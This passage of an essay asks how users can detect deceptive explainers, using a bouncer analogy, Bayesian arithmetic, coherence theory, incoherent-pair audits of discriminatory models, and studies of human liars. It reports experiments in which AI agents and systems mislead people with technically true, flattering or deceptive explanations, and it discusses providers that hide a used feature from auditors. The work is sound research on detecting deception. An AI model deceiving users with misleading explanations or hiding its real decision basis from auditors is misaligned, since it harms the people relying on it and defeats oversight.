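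Even so, 44 of the 50 participants changed their minds at least once. Two agents misled people more than 43 percent of the time, one by making many true but useless remarks about topography and traffic signals, and the other by comparing its route only with worse ones. An agent that recited formulas about distance and speed misled people 15 percent of the time, and one that flattered them about their "discerning taste" did so 18 percent of the time. When participants could choose an agent to install in their own cars, 78 percent chose one of the two that had misled people most often.

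This experiment measured persuasion, which is not quite the same as failing to notice a deception. A driver may switch routes because he doesn't much care which one he takes, or he may doubt the agent and follow it anyway. The researchers also tried an agent that made a bad recommendation without an explicit explanation, and it changed people's minds only 10.7 percent of the time. But that agent also showed the routes in a table ranked by speed, which may partly explain the low rate. Still, the travel times were on the map throughout, so people often accepted advice that they had the information to question.

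Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, had 1,192 people rate whether headlines or trivia statements were true, and revise their ratings after an AI system gave its verdict. False verdicts were more persuasive with an explanation than without one, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. People who scored well on a test of resisting their first, intuitive answer were not necessarily harder to deceive. Participants did find an explanation less credible when it didn't logically support the verdict. A user can spot that flaw in a single explanation, but a competent liar can avoid it. One of the paper's printed examples treats "the black box in a plane is black" as true, although flight recorders are orange, so the materials call for some caution.

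Users also can't rely on a feeling that they have understood. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 200 people used explanations to predict a simulated AI's decisions, in a task where outside knowledge didn't help. The explanations were 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent correct. People's ratings of themselves and the explanations matched how well they predicted only when the explanations were fully correct. If this exploratory finding holds up, the feeling of understanding is a useful guide only when the explanation has no errors.

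The closest test of whether people notice a hidden feature comes from Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. They built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. They showed 83 people its predictions for eight candidates, along with varying amounts of accurate information unrelated to how it made them. One item was the model's accuracy of 93.7 percent, which is lower than the 94.8 percent achieved by predicting that everyone will pass.

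Twelve of the 28 people who saw the least information raised a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups that saw more. People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for the others. Only three of the 83 people partly identified the features that mattered, and nobody identified them fully, although each person had eight decisions to compare.

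## What do agreement and contradiction between explanations prove?

Suppose the guest asks why the bouncer refused him, and then why the man ahead of him, also in white shoes, got in. A paired question is two questions like these, whose answers should be consistent with each other.

An honest bouncer will sometimes contradict himself on a paired question because he misremembers or speaks loosely, and a good liar will often answer one consistently. So the guest has to work out how much a contradiction should raise his suspicion and how much a consistent answer should lower it.

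### Putting numbers on an answer

Bayes' rule does this with one multiplication, if the guest thinks in odds:

odds of lying after the answer = odds of lying before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the answer if the bouncer is lying divided by its probability if he is honest. A ratio above 1 should make the guest more suspicious, a ratio below 1 should make him less suspicious, and a ratio of exactly 1 should leave his suspicion unchanged.

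Suppose that 20 percent of bouncers in this position lie, so the odds that a bouncer is lying are 1 to 4 before any questions. Suppose also that honest bouncers contradict themselves on 10 percent of paired questions and liars on 30 percent. These figures are made up. A contradiction then has a likelihood ratio of 30/10 = 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 4, a probability of 43 percent.

Among 100 bouncers, 20 lie and 80 are honest. If the guest asks each of them one paired question, 6 of the liars and 8 of the honest ones contradict themselves. So a guest who catches a contradiction is still slightly more likely to be talking to an honest bouncer than a liar.

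When the guest hears a contradiction, only the ratio matters, not how often the question catches liars. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, uses a patient whose odds of being sick are also 1 to 4, and a test that comes back positive for 90 percent of sick people and 30 percent of healthy ones. The test catches a far larger share of its targets than the guest's question does, but its ratio is also 3, so a positive result also puts the probability of sickness at 43 percent. A negative test divides the odds of sickness by seven, whereas a consistent answer barely lowers the odds of a lie, because 70 percent of liars would have given one, compared with 90 percent of honest bouncers.

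Consistent answers do add up, though. Each one multiplies the odds of lying by 70/90, so ten multiply them by about 0.08, which lowers the probability of lying from 20 percent to 2 percent. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends taking logarithms to get a better feel for the strength of evidence, since multiplications then become additions. On that scale, one contradiction offsets about four or five consistent answers.

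The guest also has to count the consistent answers, not only the contradictions. An honest bouncer who faces ten paired questions will contradict himself once on average. One contradiction in ten pairs puts the probability that the bouncer is lying at 7 percent, two put it at 23 percent, and three at 54 percent. A guest who remembers one contradiction and forgets the nine consistent pairs will estimate 43 percent instead of 7.

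### When ten answers count as one

Multiplying the ratios assumes that, once we know whether the bouncer is lying, his result on one pair doesn't help us predict his result on the next. This assumption fails if he recites a memorized story. After the first consistent answer, the other nine are bound to be consistent too, whether the story is true or false, so each has a ratio of 1. The ten answers then count as one and leave the probability at 16 percent instead of 2 percent.

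The problem is worse if liars are more consistent than honest people. Someone who plans to lie may rehearse, while an honest person answers as things occur to him. Suppose liars contradict themselves on only 5 percent of paired questions and honest bouncers still do so on 10 percent. Each consistent answer now slightly raises the probability that the bouncer is lying. Ten of them raise it from 20 to 30 percent, so the guest should draw the opposite conclusion from the same ten answers as before. A single contradiction would lower the probability from 20 to 11 percent.

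The user can't learn anything from consistency until he has some idea of how often liars and honest explainers contradict themselves under the kind of questioning he is doing. He can't safely assume that liars do it more. Psychologists have measured how consistent human liars are.

### Witnesses who have not conferred

People tend to trust agreement more than this arithmetic justifies, perhaps because they are thinking of a different situation, in which several people separately say the same thing.

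In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. If they aren't telling the truth, he wrote, "this agreement is highly unlikely", because each could have told any of a huge number of other stories. He compared such agreement to drawing a marble several times from a very large lot and getting the only white one each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes the passage.

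For example, suppose the club might object to any of 20 things about a guest, all equally likely. The guest asks three members of staff, separately, what the manager told the bouncer to look for. Each gives the true answer 40 percent of the time and otherwise names one of the other 19 things at random. If one of them says "white shoes", the chance that this is right is 40 percent. If two say it, the chance is 89 percent, and if all three do, it is 99 percent, even though each of them is wrong 60 percent of the time.

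Two assumptions make this work. One is that the witnesses are independent. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, spells out what this should mean. Let *A* be the claim that the club objects to white shoes, and let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be the first and second witness's reports of it. The reports are independent if

*P*(*E*₂ | *E*₁, *A*) = *P*(*E*₂ | *A*) and *P*(*E*₂ | *E*₁, not-*A*) = *P*(*E*₂ | not-*A*)

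After hearing the first witness's answer, the guest may still expect the second witness to give the same one, because that answer makes white shoes more likely to be the real reason. But if the guest already knew the real reason, the first answer wouldn't help him predict the second.

Agreement between witnesses is weaker evidence if they have conferred. Lewis thought it absurd to suppose that unreliable witnesses would help the truth if they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement". Olsson adds that a little influence between witnesses weakens the effect of their agreement but does not cancel it.

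Witnesses can also fail the test without speaking to each other, for instance if the manager gave each of them the same line at the start of the shift. *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* makes a related argument about miracles. Hume is usually taken to hold that we should reject any single report of a miracle, because the witness is always more likely to be lying or deluded. The standard objection is that many witnesses who haven't colluded should still persuade us. The paper argues that even those witnesses lack the kind of independence the objection needs.

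The other assumption is that false answers vary widely. Lewis's false witnesses could say almost anything, but people who want to hide why a club refused someone will tend to choose the same excuse. Suppose that whenever the real reason is something else, half of the staff's wrong answers are "white shoes". Three agreeing witnesses then raise the probability that shoes are the real reason from 5 percent to only 11 percent, rather than 99 percent. The witnesses are still independent, but each report is weak evidence because staff would often say "white shoes" even when shoes weren't the real reason.

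If explainers would give the same explanation equally often whatever the real reason, their agreement is worthless as evidence. Lewis thought so, but the philosopher Laurence BonJour argued that enough agreement among independent witnesses could make their story credible even if no single report had any credibility of its own. Lewis was right, because a worthless report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying the odds by 1 any number of times doesn't change them. Olsson proves the same for witnesses who report different but related facts, generalising an earlier proof by Michael Huemer. Huemer has since decided that his proof used the wrong definitions of independence and worthlessness. He has shown that agreement *can* help, though not that it must, under definitions he prefers.

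*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy, 2013) shows that these proofs also do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. Suppose the staff would all say "shoes" regardless, but two separately add that the manager gave the order while eating a kebab. The guest might reasonably start to think that both were there.

### One speaker agreeing with himself

The bouncer who has answered ten questions is still one witness, so agreement among his answers doesn't independently confirm any of them. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein writes that justification "consists in appealing to something independent". He imagines someone who isn't sure he has remembered a train's departure time and checks it by picturing the timetable page. Wittgenstein argues that if nothing can test the remembered page, it can't confirm the remembered time. He compares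 this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

A guest who asks a bouncer "why did you refuse me?" ten times and hears "your shoes" ten times has no more evidence than he had after the first answer. He is like someone who tries to confirm a newspaper story by buying ten copies of the same paper. The comparison fits less well if he asks about other shoes, such as sandals or white high heels. The newspaper's copies were all printed before anyone bought one, but the bouncer has to come up with a new answer each time and could contradict himself.

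How likely a lying bouncer is to contradict himself depends on the lie. If he pretends that the club refuses everyone in white shoes, he can answer nearly any question by asking himself what an honest bouncer at such a club would say. A simple false rule is therefore as easy to apply consistently as a simple true one, and may be easier than the truth if the real dress code is complicated.

The guest can learn more by comparing the bouncer's answers with his decisions. The bouncer can easily say that he turns people away for wearing white shoes, but to make his decisions match, he has to turn away light-skinned guests in white shoes whom he would rather let in. A liar may be willing to do this, but he then has to enforce the rule he invented, at least while the guest is watching.

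### Why there is no general score for coherence

Philosophers have proposed many measures of how well a set of explanations hangs together, but Bovens and Hartmann argue in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* that under no measure is a more coherent set always more likely to be true. Erik Olsson published a different proof of a similar result in 2005. Both proofs assume that the witnesses are independent and that each report is some evidence of the truth, so they apply even where agreement should help most.

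An example shows how Olsson's argument works. Two members of a club's staff name the same reason for a refusal. Each either heard the manager's order and repeats it correctly, or didn't hear it and guesses. One club has ten possible reasons and another has two, and within each club all the reasons are equally likely. The table gives the probability that the reason the two staff members agree on is the real one.

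| Chance that each of them heard the order | They agree on one of ten reasons | They agree on one of two reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 percent | 58 percent | 69 percent |
| 50 percent | 93 percent | 90 percent |

Agreement on one reason out of ten is more striking than agreement on one out of two, so some measures rate it as more coherent. But if the staff probably didn't hear the order, the reports that agree on one reason out of ten are *less* likely to be true. A measure that rates agreement on one out of two as more coherent ranks them wrongly in the other row. Whichever agreement a measure ranks higher, Olsson can choose a level of reliability that makes the ranking wrong.

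A measure can avoid this by giving every complete agreement the same score, but it then has other problems. In Olsson's example, two people both report that a die came up one. In a second group of a hundred people, 99 report a one and the last reports "one or two". The hundred agree slightly less well, but anyone would rather bet on their report. In Bovens and Hartmann's proof, the sets of three statements have the same prior probability, but which set is more likely to be true still depends on how reliable the witnesses are.

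Both results depend on some assumptions that critics have questioned. They treat coherence as depending only on what the reports say, not on who made them or how, and they use the definition of independence given above. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most promising objection is about what the comparison should hold fixed. Olsson lets the prior probability of the reported claim vary, as it does between the columns of the table, so one might say that this isn't a fair comparison of coherence alone. According to the same encyclopedia, however, holding enough things fixed would make the principle true by definition.

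Agreement can still be evidence, despite the proofs. In every cell of the table, it made the reason more probable than it was before anyone spoke. Computer simulations by Staffan Angere suggest that, on nearly all the established measures, the more coherent of two sets is usually also more probable. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) propose a measure that they say tracks truth better than its rivals, and they think coherence is probably our best guide when we lack more direct evidence.

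I think this means the guest can't judge a set of explanations by how well they fit together without also asking where they came from. With a single bouncer, he doesn't have the independent sources that even the optimists usually assume.

### When a contradiction refutes the stated reason

A contradiction can be weak evidence too. McGrew (2021), in *Confirmation, Coincidence, and Contradiction*, points out that even very reliable witnesses make honest mistakes about difficult details, so agreement on such a detail can support a story much more than contradiction counts against it. Suppose the guest asks two members of staff for the exact minute the manager gave his order. If honest witnesses agree to the minute 20 percent of the time, and people who make up the time separately agree 1 percent of the time, agreement multiplies the odds of honesty by 20, while disagreement reduces them by only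 about a fifth.

Honest bouncers may contradict themselves because, for example, they forgot an exception or couldn't see someone's feet clearly. If the guest can rule out most such causes, a contradiction is stronger evidence of lying. If doing so cut the contradiction rate for honest bouncers from 10 percent to 1 percent, while the rate for liars stayed at 30 percent, a single contradiction would raise the probability of lying from 20 to 88 percent. To refute the stated reason outright, he needs a contradiction that could not have happened if the reason were true.

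Say the bouncer refuses the guest because of his white shoes, and a minute later another man in white shoes walks in. This refutes the bouncer's explanation only under these conditions:

1. The two cases match in every relevant respect. The other man's shoes may be polished leather while the guest's are running shoes, and the club may only mind running shoes.
2. The bouncer offered the reason as sufficient. He may have meant only that white shoes count against people, and the other man may have made up for his with a good jacket.
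3. The bouncer disclosed any exceptions. The other man may be a member, and members may be allowed to wear what they like.
4. The rule was neither random nor changed in between. The bouncer may be turning away every third man in white shoes to shorten the queue, or the manager may have just dropped the rule because the club is half empty.

The broader the bouncer's explanation, the easier it is to contradict, because the counterexample has to share fewer features with the guest. If the bouncer says "nobody gets in wearing white shoes tonight, members included", any man who gets in wearing white shoes contradicts him, even if that man differs from the guest in every other way. If he says "it was your shoes, together with everything else", the guest needs to find someone who was let in and is like him in every permitted feature. The two of them would form an incoherent pair, which is harder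 to find but would show more. No fixed rule that uses only permitted features can treat such a pair differently, so the bouncer couldn't explain the difference by blaming hats instead of shoes. The guest still wouldn't know whether it was due to his skin colour, some other hidden feature or a coin toss.

The bouncer might instead mean "you would have got in wearing black shoes". The other man's case doesn't help us check this claim, because the claim is about what would have happened to the guest himself.

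Exceptions cause the most trouble in practice. An honest bouncer can't list every exception at the door, and a liar can invent one as soon as the guest points at the other man. The guest should therefore ask about exceptions before pointing. If the bouncer says "he's a member" only after the guest points, that doesn't prove much either way, but it is a new claim that the guest may be able to check by asking the man.

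Mistakes fall under the fourth condition, since they make even a fixed rule look random. A bouncer who checks 200 pairs of shoes in bad light will miss some white ones. His claim that nobody gets in wearing white shoes is then false, but he may still have refused this guest because of his shoes. Bad light is a poor explanation, though, if light-skinned men in white shoes keep getting in and dark-skinned men in white shoes never do. Automated systems can fail the same condition. A lender may update its scoring model between two applications, and a chatbot that chooses its words partly at random may answer the same question differently a minute later.

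Two explanations can contradict each other, as when the bouncer tells one man that the club bans white shoes and tells another that it allows them. At least one of these statements is false, but the first man can't tell which from the contradiction alone. The bouncer may have told him the truth and lied to the second man to be polite.

### From a false reason to a lie

Even if the guest refutes the stated reason, he hasn't shown that the bouncer lied. The calculation at the start of this section left out bouncers who confabulate, meaning that they sincerely give a false reason. Suppose that out of 100 bouncers, 20 lie, 20 confabulate and 60 give their real reason. If liars and confabulators contradict themselves on 30 percent of paired questions, and the rest on 10 percent, asking each bouncer one paired question will produce six contradictions from each group. A contradiction then raises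 the probability that the stated reason is false from 40 to 67 percent, but it raises the probability of a lie only from 20 to 33 percent.

More contradictions can make the guest practically certain that the reason is false, but they don't help the guest tell whether the explainer is lying or confabulating. A liar and a confabulator are equally likely to produce each contradiction, so the odds between them stay at 1 to 1.

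To show that the bouncer lied, the guest needs evidence that the bouncer knew the reason was false. That evidence must be more likely if the bouncer was lying than if he believed what he said. If the bouncer had given a colleague a different reason for the same refusal, that would help, though he might have changed his mind in between. A message from the manager on the bouncer's phone, "no dark skin tonight, tell them it's the shoes", would be much stronger evidence. If the bouncer had read it just before refusing the guest, he could hardly claim he believed it was the shoes.

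## How many cases must be compared to find a contradiction?

A bouncer with a fixed rule can explain away most contradictions, but not an incoherent pair, which is two guests who are alike in every permitted feature but get different decisions. A guest who suspects he was kept out because of his skin colour can therefore look for such a pair. He needs to know whether one exists and how many guests he will have to compare to find it.

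### Every hidden rule produces an incoherent pair

In the earlier notation for the club's rule *R*, an incoherent pair means that for some permitted features *p* and some hidden features *h* and *h′*,

*R*(*p*, *h*) ≠ *R*(*p*, *h′*)

Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a rule has an incoherent pair if and only if it uses a hidden feature. A rule that ignores hidden features can't have such a pair, because it treats the two guests identically.

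Conversely, if a club has no incoherent pairs, the bouncer's decisions follow a dress code and don't depend on skin colour. A list of his decisions about light-skinned guests in every possible outfit is a dress code that doesn't mention skin colour. It also matches his decisions about dark-skinned guests, because a light-skinned and a dark-skinned guest who got different decisions in the same outfit would form an incoherent pair.

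The proof guarantees that an incoherent pair exists among all possible guests, but tonight's guests may not include one. It also assumes a fixed rule, so it doesn't cover a bouncer who recognises testers and treats them better. The guest has to know every feature the bouncer is permitted to consider. If he doesn't know that the club checks bags, he may mistake two guests for an incoherent pair when one of them was carrying a bottle.

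A decider can also discriminate without producing any incoherent pairs if a permitted feature stands in for the hidden one. For example, a lender that is allowed to use postcodes openly can refuse everyone from a mostly Black neighbourhood, and two applicants with the same postcode will still get the same answer.

The definition of an incoherent pair does not refer to what the bouncer says, and Le Merrer and Trédan searched for pairs without generating any explanations. They point out that campaigners already test bouncers by sending people who differ only in a feature such as skin colour.

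A pair that the guest finds also refutes any general claim the bouncer made to either man, as long as the claim mentioned only permitted features.

Finding a contradictory pair may take a very long search. A bouncer might discriminate only against guests in green hats and yellow scarves, and nobody would notice until two such guests arrived. Le Merrer and Trédan prove only that, for every rule, checking all possible guests will reveal a pair. With 24 features that each have two values, that would mean checking almost 17 million guests.

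### A search among loan applicants

To see how long a search takes in practice, Le Merrer and Trédan used the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank clients by 24 features and labels each as a good or bad credit risk. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict the label. The networks were right about 77 percent of the time on clients outside the training data.

The experiment treated employment, sex/status, age and being a foreigner as hidden features. For each network, 50 clients were set aside, and each was given the hidden features of the other 49 in turn, with everything else unchanged. This produced 2,450 altered clients per network. Whenever the network's prediction changed, the original client and the altered one formed an incoherent pair.

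If a share *q* of pairs is incoherent, the probability that *n* randomly chosen pairs include no incoherent one is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To bring this down to 1 percent, a user needs

*n* = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − *q*)

The table compares the number of pairs that Le Merrer and Trédan print for 99 percent confidence with what this formula gives.

| Hidden features changed | Incoherent pairs | Pairs needed, as printed | Pairs needed, by arithmetic |
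| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 | about 245 |
| Sex/status | 0.27% | 2,555 | about 1,703 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 | about 327 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 301 | about 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 | about 106 |

The printed numbers can't all be right. Changing age altered fewer predictions than changing employment did, so age should need more pairs, but its printed number is lower. The formula reproduces all five printed numbers if the confidence level is 99.9 percent and the entries for age and employment are swapped, so I suspect the paper misreports both. Either way, a user needs between a hundred and a few thousand pairs.

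A user who only wants to catch the lender can often stop much sooner. If all four features vary, the user will find the first incoherent pair after about 24 pairs on average. Becoming confident that there is nothing to find takes longer, and the user can be confident only about discrimination of a given strength. If a lender used only sex/status, at the rate in the table, a user who compared 106 pairs would find no incoherent ones about three-quarters of the time.

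The rates in the table are averages over networks that differed a lot. For sex/status, the standard deviation was 0.51 percentage points, nearly twice the average, so a user could easily face a lender whose incoherent pairs are much rarer than average.

Le Merrer and Trédan also tried giving clients random values for a hidden feature, such as any age from 18 to 100. This made 8.09 percent of pairs incoherent, which would cut the search to about 55 pairs. But it also creates some odd applicants that a lender might recognise as fakes. A real applicant has only one age and one nationality, so to compare cases he has to submit false applications or find other people whose finances match his.

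### Blatant and subtle discrimination

The number of pairs depends mainly on how strongly the decider discriminates. Le Merrer and Trédan relate this number to the disparity ratio α, the acceptance rate of the disfavoured group divided by that of the other group. They cite a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 can be a sign of discrimination.

Suppose a tester picks an outfit at random and sends two guests in it, one dark-skinned and one light-skinned. Let *A* be the event that the dark-skinned guest gets in and *B* the event that the light-skinned one does, so that α = *P*(*A*)/*P*(*B*). The pair is incoherent if exactly one of them gets in, which has probability

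*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*) − 2*P*(*A* and *B*)

Now assume that any outfit good enough to get a dark-skinned guest in would also get a light-skinned guest in. Then both get in whenever the dark-skinned guest does, so *P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*), and the probability becomes

*P*(*B*) − *P*(*A*) = *P*(*B*)(1 − α)

If the club admits 60 percent of light-skinned guests and half that share of dark-skinned ones, the probability that a pair reveals a contradiction is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent. Thirteen pairs are then enough for 99 percent confidence. If the admission rate for dark-skinned guests is exactly 0.8 times the rate for light-skinned ones, the tester needs about 36 pairs.

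Deciders that accept few applicants are harder to catch. Suppose an employer accepts 5 percent of applicants from the favoured group and 2.5 percent from the other. The ratio of the two rates is still 0.5, but the tester now needs about 182 pairs, because the employer rejects both applicants in most pairs.

The assumption about outfits matters. Suppose a club admits women only with hats and men only without them, and half of each group wears a hat. The acceptance rates are equal, so the ratio α is 1 and the club looks fair, yet every man and woman who dress alike form an incoherent pair. A bouncer who tosses a coin also has an α of 1, and half of all pairs will look incoherent even though he isn't using any feature.

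So far the tester has picked his pairs at random. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies an auditor who chooses which cases to submit and wants to estimate the gap between groups' acceptance rates without reconstructing the whole model. Ajarra and Basu show that the number of queries depends partly on how many comparisons between groups a possible rule could change one at a time, without changing the others. If a lender could discriminate in any one of a thousand isolated places, the auditor may have to check many of them separately, though fewer if a rough estimate is enough. But an auditor with an accurate estimate of the gap would still miss the club with the hats, because its gap is zero.

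### When true explanations save work

An explanation might help an auditor choose which cases to compare. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calculates how much it helps when the auditor wants to know whether a model is sensitive to one feature. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs that differ only in that feature, as above. If a share ε of pairs gets different decisions, and the auditor accepts a probability δ of missing all of them, the number of pairs he needs to test grows in proportion to (1/ε) log(1/δ).

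With the right kind of explanation, the user needs only one query. Suppose a lender uses a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and approves anyone whose total is high enough. For a rejected applicant, the lender reports a counterfactual, the most similar applicant it would have approved. The smallest change that would get the applicant approved alters each feature in proportion to its weight, so the model uses age exactly when the counterfactual's age differs from the applicant's.

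The saving is smaller for a decision tree, a model that reaches a decision through a series of questions, with a different branch for each answer. The explanation lists the questions on the path to the decision. In the worst case the auditor needs about as many queries as the tree has questions and outcomes, but usually far fewer. The table shows some of the averages that Yadav and colleagues found over 1,000 runs.

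| Data and feature tested | Questions and outcomes in the tree | Queries with explanations | Queries with random testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult income, gender | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

These savings depend on the lender's honesty. The auditor stops as soon as an explanation lists the feature he is looking for, but a lender that wants to hide its use of sex will leave that feature out of every explanation.

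A third kind of explanation, called an anchor, is a statement that nearly all cases in a certain region get the same decision, such as "Applicants with an income under €20,000 and no savings are refused." In the worst case, anchors don't help, because the lender can choose true anchors that reveal nothing new. In tests on the income data, typical anchors more than halved the number of queries needed to learn a linear model.

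Yadav and colleagues also consider a provider that gives real decisions but false explanations. The auditor can check the explanations, but this may require more cases than ignoring them. If a hidden feature changes the decision in 1 percent of pairs, about 460 random pairs would reveal it with 99 percent probability. Checking an anchor's claimed accuracy to within one percentage point requires about 26,500 cases from inside the anchor's region, according to the standard bound they use. They recommend testing without explanations when the provider is likely to be lying.

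A misleading counterfactual is also hard to expose. The lender might tell a 62-year-old "you would have been approved with €300 more a month". He can test this by applying with a higher income, and it may well be true. But the lender hasn't told him that he would also have been approved at 59, which might have been the smaller change. To refute the claim that the lender chose the nearest counterfactual, he has to find a nearer one, which is hard for some kinds of model.

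### When users pool their explanations

Most users can't submit hundreds of invented applications, but rejected applicants could compare their letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study this situation, in which a group of users or a regulator collects randomly drawn cases, each with its decision and explanation, and checks whether the explanations fit the decisions.

They consider local explanations, which are supposed to hold for a region of cases around the one explained. One example is an anchor, and another is an explanation that assigns each feature a weight and describes the model as a simple weighted sum for similar applicants. The auditor can measure how often an explanation predicts the wrong decision within its region. He wants to estimate what share of explanations are wrong too often.

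Only cases that an explanation covers can test it. If an explanation covers one applicant in ten, a hundred letters will include about ten that can test it. If it covers one in a million, the group will probably never see a second relevant case. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly as one over the share of cases that an explanation covers. For any method an auditor uses with too few cases, there is some decider and some set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time.

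Combining weak evidence about many explanations doesn't get around this. The proof uses deciders whose explanations are wrong to different extents but look exactly the same to anyone who has seen only a few cases from each region.

They also show how small the regions can be. In their example, data points are spread over the surfaces of three spheres, one inside another. The model outputs "no" on the middle sphere and "yes" on the other two. An explainer uses a weighted sum to explain the decision at a point on the outer sphere, and the sum is meant to hold in a ball around that point. If the ball is large, the spheres curve too much for the sum to fit, and it gets at least a sixth of the cases wrong. If the ball is small enough for the sum to do better, the ball covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the data, where *d* is the number of features.

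With five features, that is one case in 81. With ten it is one in 19,683, and with 20 it is one in about 1.2 billion, so the auditor would need over a billion cases to expect one in the region. The example is artificial, and a real lender's model with 20 features may be much easier to explain. But Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that explanations of image classifiers have the same problem, because an explanation of one photograph rarely gives useful information about another.

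*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) supports this conclusion with bounds that apply to anchors. The auditor needs a great deal of data if the model has many small, separate regions in which decisions might vary. He can fail even if he knows the model's entire rule, because how often an explanation is right depends on how common each kind of applicant is, which he can't learn from the rule.

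Auditing is feasible when each explanation covers a large share of cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a method that uses one half of the cases to check the explanations of the other half. Suppose the auditor wants to know, to within five percentage points, what share of explanations are wrong in more than a tenth of the cases they cover, and will let that cutoff vary by half. Their bound, without constants and logarithmic factors, is about 4,400 cases if each explanation covers a tenth of applicants, and about 400,000 if each covers a thousandth. They expect anchors to be auditable for tabular data with few features, because the method that produces anchors looks for regions that cover as many cases as possible.

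They conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations of complex models. This seems too strong, because the result concerns narrow explanations and auditors who cannot choose their cases. A group that can choose its cases can send ten people in white shoes to the club. It can also look for incoherent pairs without using the explanations. Still, a liar can protect himself by giving narrow explanations, even ones that cover only the guest who hears them.

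Passing the audit wouldn't prove that the explanations are faithful either, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg acknowledge. Suppose a bouncer refuses guests only because they have dark skin, but says he refuses them for wearing white shoes. If every dark-skinned guest this month happened to wear white shoes and nobody else did, his explanation would fit every decision.

### Explanations with exceptions

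All these tests become harder if a reason can have exceptions. Li (2026), in *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations*, gives the example of a lender that approves applicants with a stable income and low debt. If it learns of a recent default, it refuses them. If they then provide a guarantor, it approves them again.

"You have a stable income and low debt" is therefore a true explanation of an approval, but the next document could overturn that approval. Li looks for a set of facts that settles the decision whatever other facts emerge, which he calls a robust core. Stable income, low debt and a guarantor form a robust core for approval here, because a default would no longer change the decision. A lender that tells a refused applicant only about his default says nothing false, but it omits that a guarantor would have got him the loan.

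A single later fact that reverses the decision refutes a claimed core. Confirming that no such fact exists is much harder, because facts can matter in combination. With ten yes-or-no facts still to come, there are 1,024 combinations to check. Li proves that this problem is coNP-complete for approvals, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and computer scientists doubt that one exists. Finding the smallest core for an approval is harder still. For refusals, checking a core is quick, but finding the smallest one is hard.

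These are worst cases, and ordinary rules may be far easier. Li trained decision trees on credit, income and medical data, reduced to at most 12 yes-or-no features. Cores typically contained one to four facts, and the largest contained five. In examples designed to be difficult, the core could include half of all the facts.

Li's method requires the complete rule, which a user with black-box access doesn't have. But the user can ask the lender in advance for the rule's exceptions, then test the answer on applicants who differ in the facts those exceptions depend on.

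## Do human liars contradict themselves under repeated questioning?

Most people expect liars to contradict themselves. *The devil is in the detail*, by Hudson, Vrij and colleagues, reports that 82 percent of police officers in a 2003 survey believed truthful people are more consistent than liars from one statement to the next, and that lay people express similar views. *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?* describes inconsistency as the reason people most often give for disbelieving someone. Lawyers often use inconsistencies to attack witnesses in court.

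If this belief is right, the guest can learn a lot by asking the bouncer about the shoes several times. But people are poor at catching liars. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (Masip and colleagues, 2016) cites a meta-analysis (a study pooling the results of other studies) by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, who found that people judge correctly about 54 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. People whose jobs require them to spot lies do no better than anyone else.

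### Repeating a story and rebuilding one

In 1999, the psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall proposed the "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis to explain why liars might be more consistent than honest people. A liar expects to tell his story again, so he prepares it, remembers what he said and repeats it. An honest person worries less about matching his earlier statement and tries to recall the event itself. Because memory reconstructs an event each time, his second account will add some details, drop others and perhaps change a few.

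A guest who trusts the more consistent of two bouncers can end up trusting the liar. Suppose the honest bouncer says on Saturday that he refused the guest over his white trainers, and on Sunday adds that they had a red stripe and that the laces were undone. The lying bouncer says "white trainers" on both days.

To test the hypothesis, researchers compare two statements by the same person and count the details he repeats, omits, adds or contradicts. Granhag and Strömwall (2001) showed 24 students a staged event, and an interrogator questioned each of them about it three times over 11 days. Half told the truth and half lied. In a 2002 paper, the same researchers analysed statements collected in the same way and found no direct contradictions. Liars and truth-tellers repeated and omitted similar shares of their details. The liars added more new details than the truth-tellers, which doesn't fit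 the hypothesis, but these truth-tellers had plenty of time to prepare and may have had less to reconstruct.

Repeated questioning also did little to help the 144 people who judged these students on video. Those who saw all three interrogations before giving a verdict did no better than those who saw only one, but those who gave one verdict after the first interrogation and another after the third improved.

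*Partners in crime* (Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson, 2003) compared 10 pairs of people who had eaten lunch together with 10 pairs who only claimed they had, questioning each person twice. The lying pairs agreed with each other more than the truthful pairs did. Individual liars were as consistent over time as individual truth-tellers, and the truth-tellers added more new details. The researchers found three contradictions in all the statements from these 40 people.

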